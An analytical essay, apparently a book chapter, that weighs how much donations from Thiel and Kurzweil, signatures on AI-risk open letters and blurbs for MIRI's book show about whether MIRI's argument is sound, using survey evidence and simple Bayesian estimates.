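Karlan and List think that people took the Gates Foundation's name as a sign of quality, with small donors following its lead because it can afford to investigate a charity thoroughly and they can't. To test this more directly, they described TechnoServe to a sample of Americans and asked them to rate its quality. Of those who learned that the Gates Foundation supported it, 35% rated it as high quality, compared with 27% of the comparison group. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when they analysed the answers on the full five-point scale. In another experiment, on the charity-rating website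 Charity Navigator, a list of child malnutrition charities raised twice as much money when it was labelled as chosen by the Gates Foundation, although the number of donors didn't increase.

The evidence fits other explanations too. A famous name may attract attention, or people may enjoy doing what celebrities do. Karlan and List concluded in an earlier version of their paper that the match worked "primarily" as a quality signal, but in the 2020 version they say only that the results are consistent with this and that the alternatives remain open.

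If the quality explanation is right, the small donors made a sensible inference about TechnoServe, whose work a large foundation can inspect. They were judging whether the organisation was competent, and the experiments did not measure what they thought of any theory behind its work. For a research charity such as the Singularity Institute, the equivalent inference would be that its staff are capable. A reader who also infers that its argument is sound is assuming that the famous donor examined the argument and gave because of it.

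Research on giving offers some reason to doubt that donors generally examine a charity's arguments before they give. Karlan and List cite laboratory work by Berman and colleagues in which information about a charity's cause shifted donations more than information about its effectiveness. They also describe a mailing that added a few paragraphs about a scientific evaluation of the charity. People who had previously given large sums gave more and people who had given small sums gave less, so the addition had no effect on average. Perhaps very large donors are more careful, but the size of even their gifts is hard to interpret. In a model by the economist James Andreoni, which Karlan and List summarise, only an extraordinarily large gift from the lead donor can show that a charity is of high quality.

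### What Thiel said he was paying for

Thiel began funding the institute in 2005, and in 2006 he, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil created the Summit at Stanford University, according to a book excerpt in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*. His $250,000 was a third to a half of the institute's income in the year before the 2011 interview, but that share mostly shows how much the institute needed him. If other donors had given $2.25 million, his share would have been 10% without any change in his beliefs.

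The best evidence of those beliefs is what Thiel said while he was giving the money. Ronald Bailey, a science journalist, interviewed him at the second Summit in 2007 for Reason's *Technology Is at the Center* and asked why he supported the institute. Thiel replied that it was "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". In his philanthropy, he said, he looked for worthwhile causes that would take 20, 30 or 40 years to pay off, too long for a company to wait. He also wanted causes that governments and universities avoided because they were unconventional or did not fit a political agenda. He thought such causes were systematically underfunded. He called the institute "a great example" and also cited research on radical life extension, to which he had pledged a $3.5 million matching grant the year before.

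This rule selects causes that are important and neglected. The institute could have met it even if its argument for Friendliness theory contained a serious mistake that nobody had found.

Bailey also asked whether Thiel was betting that there would be a Singularity, the point at which technology produces intelligence greater than human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to predict. Thiel would not put a probability on it. He said it might come through computers, enhanced humans, biotechnology or nanotechnology, and that it was very hard to know which trend would dominate. If computer chips stopped improving at their usual pace, he said, AI might take centuries. He compared the Singularity to a communist revolution as seen from the early twentieth century, when nobody could have put a probability on one but people would have been right to worry about it. His answers support taking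 the possibility seriously, which is a much weaker claim than the institute's view that an AGI would destroy humanity unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals.

In the summer of 2011 the institute ran a fundraiser in which other supporters, Thiel not among those listed, promised to match up to $125,000 in donations. The appeal quoted him as a co-founder of PayPal and a donor. His statement has four parts, and each says something different:

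- He was interested in providing a forum for research on how to make AI friendly to humans rather than hostile. This names the institute's goal and implies that hostile AI is possible. Wanting research on a question does not commit anyone to a particular answer, however.
- The institute combined very talented people with the right problem. This praises the staff and the choice of subject.
- It had done a great deal with little money. This is a judgement about efficiency.
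- The key question for him as an investor was "leverage", or where a small amount could make a big difference. This is the reasoning of the threshold calculation, in which a donor compares a small stake with a large possible gain.

Thiel's statement does not mention utility functions, a sudden jump to AGI or the claim that a machine will wipe out humanity by default. Someone who thought the institute's reasoning was wrong on all three could sincerely have made the same statement. It repeats the reasons he gave Bailey in 2007, and there is no reason to think he was hiding others. The institute's staff told Karnofsky how Tallinn had tested their ideas, but they gave no such account of Thiel.

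### Thiel's later accounts

After his book *Zero to One* came out in 2014, an audience member asked Thiel whether he was as afraid of AI as Elon Musk was. *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* transcribes his answer, which is closer to the institute's views than anything he said in 2007. He compared the arrival of general AI to aliens landing on the planet, when the first question would be whether they were friendly. He worried about it less because he thought it unlikely to happen soon, but he called it a "tail risk" and probably the one worrying area of technology, because he thought nobody had any idea how to make such a machine friendly.

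The last remark is one of the institute's own premises. Thiel's view of the timing is also compatible with the institute's argument, which, as Karnofsky summarised it, allowed up to a century for AGI to arrive. But people who call something a tail risk usually think it improbable, while the institute thought that building an AGI without Friendliness theory would probably lead to disaster. A commenter under the transcript said that Thiel had been MIRI's top donor throughout its history. If so, the organisation's largest backer agreed with part of its case and gave no sign of accepting the rest.

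By 2023 Thiel remembered the institute quite differently. In a talk at the Oxford Union, partly transcribed in *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), he said it had "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology", while recognising a need to be a little careful. When he met many of the same people again in about 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast. He thought the group had gone from transhumanism, the hope of using technology to transcend human limits, to something "Luddite". He took Yudkowsky's April 2022 post as confirmation, because it announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy on the grounds that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem.

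This recollection is hard to reconcile with what the institute was saying when Thiel funded it. The institute started in 2000 hoping to speed up AI development, but Yudkowsky had turned his attention to the dangers by the time Thiel's money arrived. Reason described the institute's chief goal in 2007 as making sure AI would be friendly. In 2011 the staff told Karnofsky they were wary of developing commercial innovations because spreading knowledge that helped people build AGI could be dangerous and work against their mission, a concern few accelerationists would express.

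Thiel may have remembered the institute wrongly, or by 2023 he may have wanted to explain away a gift he regretted. He may also have thought of it as an accelerationist group all along. If so, he supplied a large part of its income while misunderstanding its central purpose, and his support was no evidence for the argument. But he also recalled that people in the field had expected to "work really hard" to make AI friendly, so he cannot have missed the idea entirely.

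Thiel's remarks since then have been mixed. On Joe Rogan's podcast in August 2024, he called the "scary, dystopian AI narrative" far more compelling than its rival, and said of the effective altruists, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, "I think this time around they are winning the arguments". *Thiel on AI and racing with China* reports these remarks as a pleasant surprise. But winning an argument can mean being right or only persuading the audience, and a compelling narrative can be false. In a *New York Times* interview the following year, Thiel guessed that AI was roughly as big as the internet in the late 1990s. That guess conflicts with the starting point of MIRI's case, which is that AI will go well beyond the human level.

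In September 2025 Thiel gave a series of private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist. The *Washington Post* obtained recordings, and Gizmodo reported his claim that in the twenty-first century the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. He and Sam Wolfe have since developed the idea in two essays for the religious journal *First Things*. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that, under this theory, climate activists and AI safety researchers are unknowingly helping to build the treaties, shared regulations and moratoriums that a future world tyrant would need.

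These attacks are mainly on the remedy rather than on the arguments Thiel once funded, and his view of the remedy has hardly changed. In 2007 Bailey asked him about a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Joy to give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too dangerous. Thiel said it was "not even wrong". He argued that if virtuous people gave these technologies up, evil people would develop them, and that only a totalitarian world state could prevent that. He wanted free countries to "hit the accelerator really hard". MIRI now proposes a worldwide halt, which the institute did not do when he was funding it. Someone with Thiel's 2007 views could therefore have supported the institute then and opposed MIRI today without changing his mind.

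Thiel's hostility is also weak evidence against MIRI's case that AI is dangerous. A commenter on *Peter Thiel's speech at Oxford Debating Union* noted that his talk contained no arguments against the danger itself. Lichtenberg observes that the people Thiel's theory condemns are the ones who would regulate his businesses. *Thiel on AI and racing with China* describes him as a founding investor in OpenAI and a major investor in the AI laboratory DeepMind. None of this shows that he is insincere, but a reader who discounts his gifts because he had other reasons to make them should discount his attacks in the same way.

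### Kurzweil's board seat and his own theory

Kurzweil was already famous for predicting the Singularity in his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* when he spoke at the first Summit in 2006. He spoke at several later ones and was a director of the institute from 2007 to 2010. Directors share responsibility for running a charity, so becoming one suggests more confidence in the organisation than attending its conference does. Outsiders could easily conclude that Kurzweil and Yudkowsky thought alike. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist admits that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

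Kurzweil had published his own answer to the problem before he joined the board. He expected humans and machines to merge, with tiny devices in the bloodstream and brain extending people's minds until the distinction between human and artificial intelligence no longer mattered. He thought AI would grow out of many separate projects and become part of human bodies and institutions. It would therefore reflect human values because it would, in effect, be human. The institute's argument instead assumes a machine that is separate from humanity and has its own goal.

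Kurzweil knew the institute's alternative. His book *The Singularity Is Near* describes Yudkowsky's work on keeping an AI friendly once it can change its own design, and reports Yudkowsky's warning that the designers would have to get it right the first time. Kurzweil did not dismiss this, but he said that nothing could give absolute protection against strong AI, and that the best hope of making technology embody human values was an open free-market system in which progress comes in small steps and people accept or reject each one. In a 2014 essay for *Time*, he argued that the most important way to keep AI safe was to improve human governance and social institutions.

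The two approaches are partly compatible. A person might favour open markets and strong institutions and still want a few specialists working on Friendliness theory in case those fail, and Kurzweil may have seen it that way. But he plainly did not think that humanity's survival depended on the theory, and the institute did not claim that he did. In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky, the institute's leading thinker, listed people who each had a different "obvious solution" to the problem of friendly AI, and he gave Kurzweil's as merging humans with AIs. Kurzweil had sat on the board for about three years while holding a theory that Yudkowsky regarded as a rival to his own.

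Thiel did not share Kurzweil's theory either. In Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, he called *The Singularity Is Near* "hyperoptimistic" and objected to a vision of the future in which all anybody has to do is sit back and eat popcorn. He thought the outcome depended on what people did. On that point he was closer to the institute than Kurzweil was. The institute's two most famous supporters disagreed with each other, so their support can't easily be read as agreement with a common set of arguments.

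### Was Karnofsky right about them?

Karnofsky had the impression that Thiel and Kurzweil both disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to him to think that faster innovation in general was good, which was in tension with the view that AGI would be catastrophic by default and that only the institute was paying enough attention to Friendliness. Kurzweil seemed to him to think that safety came from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky said he agreed with what he had heard both of them say on these subjects.

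Karnofsky was right about Kurzweil, whose book and later essay both support his reading. His reading of Thiel is accurate but incomplete. Thiel did tell Bailey in 2007 that he wanted to push the accelerator harder, but the tension is weaker than Karnofsky suggested. In the same interview Thiel said that some technologies should be fostered and that there were others "we should be more careful about", and a few years later he singled out AI as the exception to his enthusiasm. Someone can want faster progress in medicine, energy and transport and still want people to work on friendly AI before AI arrives. Thiel's 2011 statement named that goal, so it was at least part of what he thought he was funding.

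His later opinions may also differ from those he held in the earlier period. He mocked Yudkowsky in 2025 but may have found him persuasive in 2006, and both the institute and the technology changed a great deal in between. The 2007 interview is therefore better evidence of his earlier views than the Oxford talk. In the interview, he was unsure whether the Singularity would happen at all or which technology would cause it. This uncertainty is not disagreement, but it is weaker than the agreement a reader might have assumed on seeing his name in the appeal.

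By a rough estimate, Thiel's funding should have barely changed a reader's view of the institute's argument. Thiel also backed life extension, the construction of settlements at sea and other unconventional projects, and by his own account he looked for important problems that nobody else would fund. Suppose he had a 50% chance of supporting the institute if its argument had convinced him and a 40% chance if it had not. Suppose also that he was a fair judge of such arguments, with a 40% chance of being convinced by a sound one and a 10% chance of being convinced by an unsound one. He would then have given the money 44% of the time if the argument was sound and 41% of the time if it was unsound. The likelihood ratio is about 1.07, so a reader who had thought the argument 20% likely to be sound should have raised that to 21%.

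No such estimate is necessary for Kurzweil, because he had written down what he thought would make AI safe. A reader who knew this could learn nothing more about his opinion of Friendliness theory from his seat on the institute's board.

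## What do people agree to when they sign an open letter or praise a book about AI risk?

Donating to an organisation or joining its board doesn't involve stating a view of its arguments, so readers have to look elsewhere to learn what Thiel or Kurzweil thought of the Singularity Institute's argument. Open letters and book endorsements do contain statements, and people presumably believe the statements they put their names to. In spring 2023, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) checked this by asking people who had signed a famous open letter about AI why they had done so.

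### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the letter in March 2023. FLI called on AI laboratories to take a six-month break from training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It wrote that the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. More than 50,000 people signed within two months.

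Few signatories had any say in the wording. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. Everyone else first heard of the letter when asked to sign it, and could only accept the text as it stood or decline to sign.

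For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of 26%. They spoke to 21 people, and the others answered written questions. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

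Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Several thought a pause was unrealistic or the wrong step. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warn about. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter and did not "buy into it all".

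Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, signed the letter after weighing it up and finding that on average its sentiment matched his own. "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this," he said. Most signatories seem to have decided in the same way.

Some signatories did support the request. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it would be particularly wise to step back and give everybody a chance to breathe. James Koppel, who works on software quality, went further than the letter. He was mainly worried about existential risk, did not think any system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop, and argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity would be reason enough to stop. The list of signatories does not distinguish Koppel's position from Vardi's.

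### Why they signed anyway

Every signatory who contributed thought that AI development was moving too fast, and most hoped the letter would make somebody pay attention. Struckman and Kupiec sort their hopes by audience:

- **Developers.** Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious when their competitors were not. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anyone with a chance to build the first AGI would let a group of researchers get in the way.
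- **Regulators.** Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Perilli thought that nothing else could have attracted as much attention from the press and from governments.
- **The public.** Koppel would do a lot to persuade even one person to take AI risk more seriously. Joe Kwon, who works on making AI models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed.

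Vardi signed the letter because many technology leaders, some from industry, were saying publicly for the first time that AI was too important to leave to the free market. He could agree with that and still reject FLI's arguments for a pause.

The signatories also had different dangers in mind, including misinformation, fraud, people growing attached to chatbots, job losses, the power of a few large companies and the poor treatment of workers who label data. "Doomsday is not upon us," said Vardi, who wanted to deal with present dangers first. Andrew Barto helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. He warned that a system will optimise the objective its designers specify, which may not be what they really want, and that they cannot know the result beforehand. His worry was closer to MIRI's premise that a superintelligence would have the wrong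 goals, but he had reached it through his own work.

The study has serious limits. It was an undergraduate course paper that had not been peer-reviewed, and it had, in its own words, an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". Three quarters of the people contacted did not take part. Those with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves than those who simply agreed with the letter, which would make disagreement look more common than it was. The main findings are also given in phrases such as "almost none" and "a large majority" rather than as counts. However, all the interviewees read and approved what was written about them, so Vardi is unlikely to have been misquoted.

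The study therefore cannot show what share of the 50,000 disagreed with the letter. It does show that well-informed people sign texts they largely disagree with and have sensible reasons for doing so. At the time, the Future of Life Institute wrote in its answers to common questions that not all the signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent" and that this was fine. It also admitted that pranksters had added some people's names without their knowledge before it improved its checks.

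### The case for a single sentence

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement. Signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI quotes this sentence at the start of *The Problem*. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

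The organisers kept the text short on purpose. According to *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, said that the main message can get lost in a longer statement and that "people might object to small details". He also defended leaving out policy proposals, saying he hoped the statement would inspire more thought about which policies could reduce the risks.

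CAIS also said, in a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of AI, and that it hoped a succinct statement might overcome this. The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* gives a related aim, to bring these risks further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can state in public without seeming extreme. A researcher who privately feared extinction in 2023 could see from the list of signatories that Hinton and Bengio were willing to voice that concern publicly.

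Organisers who want to show that many experts share a belief should ask them to sign a short statement of that belief and nothing else. Vardi's signature on the pause letter is hard to interpret because he could have been agreeing with any part of it. A single sentence contains less to disagree with, so a signature on it should be better evidence that the signatory believes what it says.

Even so, at least one prominent signatory misread the sentence. Bruce Schneier, a leading expert on computer security, signed it, but two days after its release he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had taken the statement to express his own view, that AI is a danger comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but no cause for panic. He had paid too little attention to the word "extinction", and the headlines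 saying that experts were warning of extinction surprised him. He ended by saying that he should learn not to sign group statements.

Other people signed for reasons that had little to do with how AI might cause extinction. Meyer asked the environmentalist Bill McKibben why he had signed when the campaign might distract from climate change. McKibben's answer was about how governments respond to warnings in general. He said he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

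The laboratory heads may have had another motive. Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer observes that the 22-word statement is hardly more nuanced, but it doesn't call for a pause. He suspects that leaders such as Altman liked it because it made their technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing. They may also have been sincere, but we can't tell from signatures that committed their companies to nothing.

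### The call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, and published its full text in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. In 30 words, the signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can proceed safely and stay in control, and until the public strongly supports the work.

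The signatories were a varied group. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counts over 50,000 signatories, including religious leaders and five Nobel laureates, and calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

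Anyone who signed the statement took a position on policy, unlike those who signed the CAIS sentence. The signatures of Bannon and Prince Harry are decent evidence that they want a prohibition, but the text contains no reason for one. Its preamble lists a range of worries, from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to threats to national security and human extinction. According to the preamble, the statement's purpose is to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A bishop who thinks that such machines would offend human dignity and a researcher who accepts every step of MIRI's argument can both sign, and each benefits from the other signing.

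A signatory who demands scientific consensus presumably believes that scientists do not yet agree that anyone could build superintelligence safely. MIRI would agree, but so would many people who think its account of goal-directed machines is wrong.

### What a shorter text gains and loses

The three texts ask for different kinds of agreement:

| Text | What a signatory affirms about the danger | What a signatory affirms about the remedy | Reasons in the text |
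|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Laboratories are racing to build systems that nobody can reliably control | A six-month pause on training above GPT-4, with other measures | Several, including some about catastrophe |
| CAIS statement, May 2023 | Extinction from AI is a risk that deserves global priority | None | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Safe development does not yet have scientific consensus | A prohibition with two conditions for lifting it | None |

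A statement's length doesn't determine how much its signatories commit to. The superintelligence statement is only eight words longer than the CAIS one, but it commits its signatories to much more. The signature totals don't show that brevity attracts the most names, because the pause letter was the longest of the three and still gained 50,000 signatures. FLI's lists were also open to the general public, while the CAIS list had hundreds of mostly expert signatories. Better evidence for the effect of brevity is that Altman, Hassabis and other leading figures signed the one-sentence CAIS statement but not the pause letter.

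An example shows what an organiser loses by leaving the reasons out of a letter. Suppose the organiser invites 1,000 people to sign, and all are fair judges in the sense used earlier, with a 40% chance of accepting a sound argument and a 10% chance of accepting an unsound one. The organiser has two drafts. The long draft sets out a specific argument, and we assume at first that only people who accept the argument will sign it. The short draft states only that AI is dangerous. Everyone who accepts the argument will sign the short draft too, and so will half of the others, who worry about AI for their own reasons.

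The middle row of the table is for the long draft, with one assumption changed. The new assumption is that 30% of the people who do not accept the argument sign anyway, as Vardi did, to draw attention to the subject.

| Draft | Signatures if the argument is sound | Signatures if it is unsound | Likelihood ratio of one signature | A reader at 20% moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, only the convinced sign | 400 | 100 | 4 | 50% |
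| Long, 30% of the unconvinced also sign | 580 | 370 | 1.57 | 28% |
| Short, half of the unconvinced also sign | 700 | 550 | 1.27 | 24% |

The short draft collects more names whether or not the argument is sound, and each name is weaker evidence for the argument. It has the same ratio as the old friend's endorsement in the two-route model, because half of the unconvinced people sign in both cases. (What a reader should make of the total, as opposed to a single name, depends on whether the signatories judged independently, a question for later.)

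The middle row of the table matters most in practice. A signature on a letter that contains an argument is strong evidence for the argument only if people who disagree with it refuse to sign. Struckman and Kupiec found that many sign anyway. An organisation could therefore publish its entire case in a letter signed by eminent people and still learn little about how many of them accept it.

CAIS wanted to show that serious people worry about extinction, and FLI wanted to show that opposition to superintelligence is broad. Neither was trying to prove a specific argument, so none of this counts against them. But a reader would be wrong to take Hinton's signature on either statement as his judgement of MIRI's reasoning.

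### What 33 people affirmed about MIRI's book

People who praise a book choose their own words, so their praise may be better evidence of what they agree with than a signature on an open letter. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), published that September, sets out MIRI's case at full length. Its publisher's page carries praise from 33 named people and seven extracts from press reviews.

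The table sorts the 33 people by what they affirm on that page. Each person counts once, in the lowest row whose rule their wording there satisfies, regardless of what they have said elsewhere. The count excludes press extracts because reviewing a book is not the same as endorsing it.

| What the endorser affirms | Coding rule | Count | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The book is worth reading | Praises the book or calls its subject important, but treats the danger as the authors' view or as an open question | 9 | Steve Bannon, Liv Boeree, Vitalik Buterin, Fiona Hill, Huw Price, Bart Selman, Jack Shanahan, Suzanne Spaulding, Tim Urban |
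| The risk is real | States or takes for granted that advanced AI could do grave harm | 15 | Scott Alexander, Yoshua Bengio, Ben Bernanke, Christopher Clark, Dorothy Sue Cobble, R.P. Eddy, Joan Feigenbaum, Joely Fisher, Stephen Fry, Grimes, Patton Oswalt, Mark Ruffalo, Bruce Schneier, Emma Sky, Yishan Wong |
| The argument is compelling | Calls the case persuasive or true, or credits the authors with showing that their conclusion is right | 7 | Scott Aaronson, Frances Fisher, Daniel Kokotajlo, Emmett Shear, Max Tegmark, Alex Winter, Jon Wolfsthal |
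| The policy is right | Credits the authors with the right way to prevent the disaster, or calls for a halt to superintelligence | 2 | George Church, Jaan Tallinn |

So 24 of the 33, or 73%, say only that the book is worth reading or that the risk is real. The other nine say something in favour of the argument or the remedy.

Between 4 and 11 of the 33 people endorse the argument or the remedy, depending on how strictly their words are read. A stricter coder might count only explicit praise for the case itself, which would leave four people. Wolfsthal found it "compelling", the actor Alex Winter called the book a "persuasive warning", the actor Frances Fisher wrote that it "tells the truth", and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected readers to finish it "fully convinced" that governments should be more cautious. The other five would move up to the second row. Tegmark, for example,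 writes that the book "reveals" a suicide race, which may be a strong way of agreeing with the conclusion. A more generous coder might add Bernanke and the historian Christopher Clark, who praise the book's "account" of the risks as compelling and rigorous.

Hardly any endorsers mention a particular step in the reasoning. Joan Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Yale, comes closest. She refers to the dangers of artificial brains that are "grown, not crafted", the authors' phrase for MIRI's premise that developers train AI systems rather than designing them piece by piece. Fiona Hill, a former official at the White House National Security Council, describes a machine that doesn't need humanity and is able to eliminate it, but she presents this as the authors' analysis.

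Even fewer endorsers express support for the remedy, and none of the 33 mentions a ban, a halt or a treaty. Both entries in the last row depend on a generous reading. Church, a geneticist at Harvard, writes that the book shows how people "can and should prevent superhuman AI from killing us all", and Tallinn calls it the definitive book on resisting the urge to build superintelligent machines. The actor Patton Oswalt recommends the book as a survival guide but says it is "too late to stop" AI, which contradicts MIRI's main proposal. Several endorsers want "guardrails", which could mean anything from a worldwide halt to a safety test.

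The endorsers may believe more than they wrote. Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, is in the first row because he calls the book essential reading and a starting point for discussion. Yet MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* lists him among those already on record as seriously worried about smarter-than-human AI. In a single sentence of praise, Bannon tells everyone to get the book and read it, but he went further a month after publication by signing the call for a prohibition. The counts show how much a reader can learn from the praise alone.

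### Wolfsthal, Bernanke, Bengio and Schneier

Four of these endorsements show how much depends on the wording. Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear weapons expert who worked in the Obama White House, writes that the book makes "a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation". This praises the argument for a specific conclusion, including how probable it is. He may still have doubts, but he would have had little reason to write this if he thought the argument was poor. His call for "collective and effective action" by governments is much vaguer.

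Bernanke, a Nobel laureate in economics and former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, also calls the book a "compelling" account of "the existential risks that highly advanced AI could pose to humanity", and he recommends it. A compelling account may be convincing or just gripping. And "could pose" is compatible with a risk of 1%, whereas the authors think disaster is nearly certain if anyone builds a superintelligence.

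Bengio's endorsement is more careful still. He says that the book outlines "a thought-provoking scenario" of how the risks of AI could transform the world, and that exploring such possibilities helps to bring out critical risks and questions. He doesn't say that the scenario is likely or that the reasons for expecting it are good. Bengio had signed the extinction statement and advised on the pause letter, so he was hardly afraid of seeming alarmist. He could easily have praised the argument, but he called the scenario thought-provoking instead. This is weak evidence that he disagrees with the argument, because the endorsement is a single sentence written as a favour to a publisher.

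Schneier calls the book sober and readable, refers to "the very real risks of AI", and says that both sceptics and believers need to understand its arguments. The risks he mentions need not include extinction, though someone who read only this praise would probably take him for a believer. Two years earlier, he had written that he did not think AI posed a risk of extinction. In the same post, he agreed with three other researchers that runaway AI was probably some way off and that more urgent harms, such as growing inequality and the abuse of AI by governments and companies, deserved more weight. He also quoted his 2018 book, which described the fear of AI as "a mirror of our own society". He may have changed his mind by 2025, since AI had improved a great deal. His praise is consistent with either view, so it is not evidence that he now accepts the book's argument.

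### How the praise was chosen and cut

Other people decide which of an endorser's words to print. The book's website has two pages of praise, and the shorter one, *Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes significant cuts to several endorsements. Spaulding, a former senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, called the subject incredibly serious and added that readers need not agree with the book's "prediction or prescriptions". The shorter page includes only the first part. It also omits Schneier's remark about sceptics and believers. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a 70% chance that his readers would one day admit they should have listened to the authors, but the shorter page leaves out that forecast and keeps only "Everyone should read this book."

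Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, thought the book valuable "regardless of where one stands on Yudkowsky and Soares's central argument". That line appears on the longer page, *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but not on the shorter page or the publisher's. All three keep his statement that he is sceptical that AI will lead to human extinction, which MIRI could have cut. Wolfsthal's endorsement was also shortened. The claim in the short version was an aside in the original, so the cut gives it more emphasis without changing what he affirmed.

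Different versions of an endorsement can lead to different classifications. On the longer page, Aaronson only asks people to read the book, debate its ideas and keep its thesis in mind when they discuss AI. That wording would put him in the first row of the table.

How endorsers are selected also matters. In its post on the endorsements, MIRI says it sent advance copies to many people and that the response "wasn't all enthusiasm". Anyone who disliked the book could ignore the request, and publishers don't print refusals. A job applicant also chooses her own referees, but she has to choose from a few former employers who know her work well, while an author can approach hundreds of well-known people, few of whom know the subject.

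Some of the filtering hid favourable opinions. The same post reports that many members of the US Congress, officials and their staff declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private. They stayed silent out of caution, not because they rejected the book. A reader therefore cannot tell from the printed names what share of the people who received the book liked it.

MIRI's own conclusion from the endorsements is mainly about public opinion. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares notes that many of the endorsers had no previous relationship with the organisation and that some were initially quite sceptical. He takes their praise as unusual evidence that the world is ready to talk openly about the problem. The praise supports this conclusion much better than it would support a claim that the book's argument is sound. A former chairman of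 the Federal Reserve who recommends a book with this title is an example of a respected person talking openly, whatever he thinks of the reasoning inside. It is uncertain how typical he is, given how MIRI and the publisher found him.

### Does the praise show that the authors are not cranks?

Someone who picks up a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may well suspect that its authors are cranks. Most books that predict the end of the world deserve to be ignored, and nobody has time to refute them all. Praise from a Nobel laureate, a retired general and a leading security expert quickly gives readers a reason to think this one is different. This is the best defence of printing such praise, and it is a good but limited one.

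Suppose that a reader sees three possibilities. She gives a 50% chance that the book is the work of cranks, a 30% chance that it is serious but mistaken, and a 20% chance that its argument is sound. She thinks that a crank's book would have a 1% chance of winning this kind of praise. A serious book would have a 20% chance, whether or not it was right, because people such as Shanahan will praise a serious book that has not convinced them. After seeing the praise, she should change her estimates as follows:

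| Possibility | Before the praise | After the praise |
|---|---|---|
| The work of cranks | 50% | 5% |
| Serious but mistaken | 30% | 57% |
| Sound | 20% | 38% |

Her confidence in the argument nearly doubles, so the praise is some evidence that the argument is sound. But the whole increase comes from ruling out the possibility that the authors are cranks. The odds between the other two possibilities stay at three to two against the argument. If she had been certain from the start that the authors were serious, she would have begun at 40% and stayed there, because no amount of this kind of praise could raise her confidence above that.

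The result depends on how often cranks get such praise. If she thought a determined publicist could get it for a crank's book 10% of the time, her confidence in the argument would rise only from 20% to 27%.

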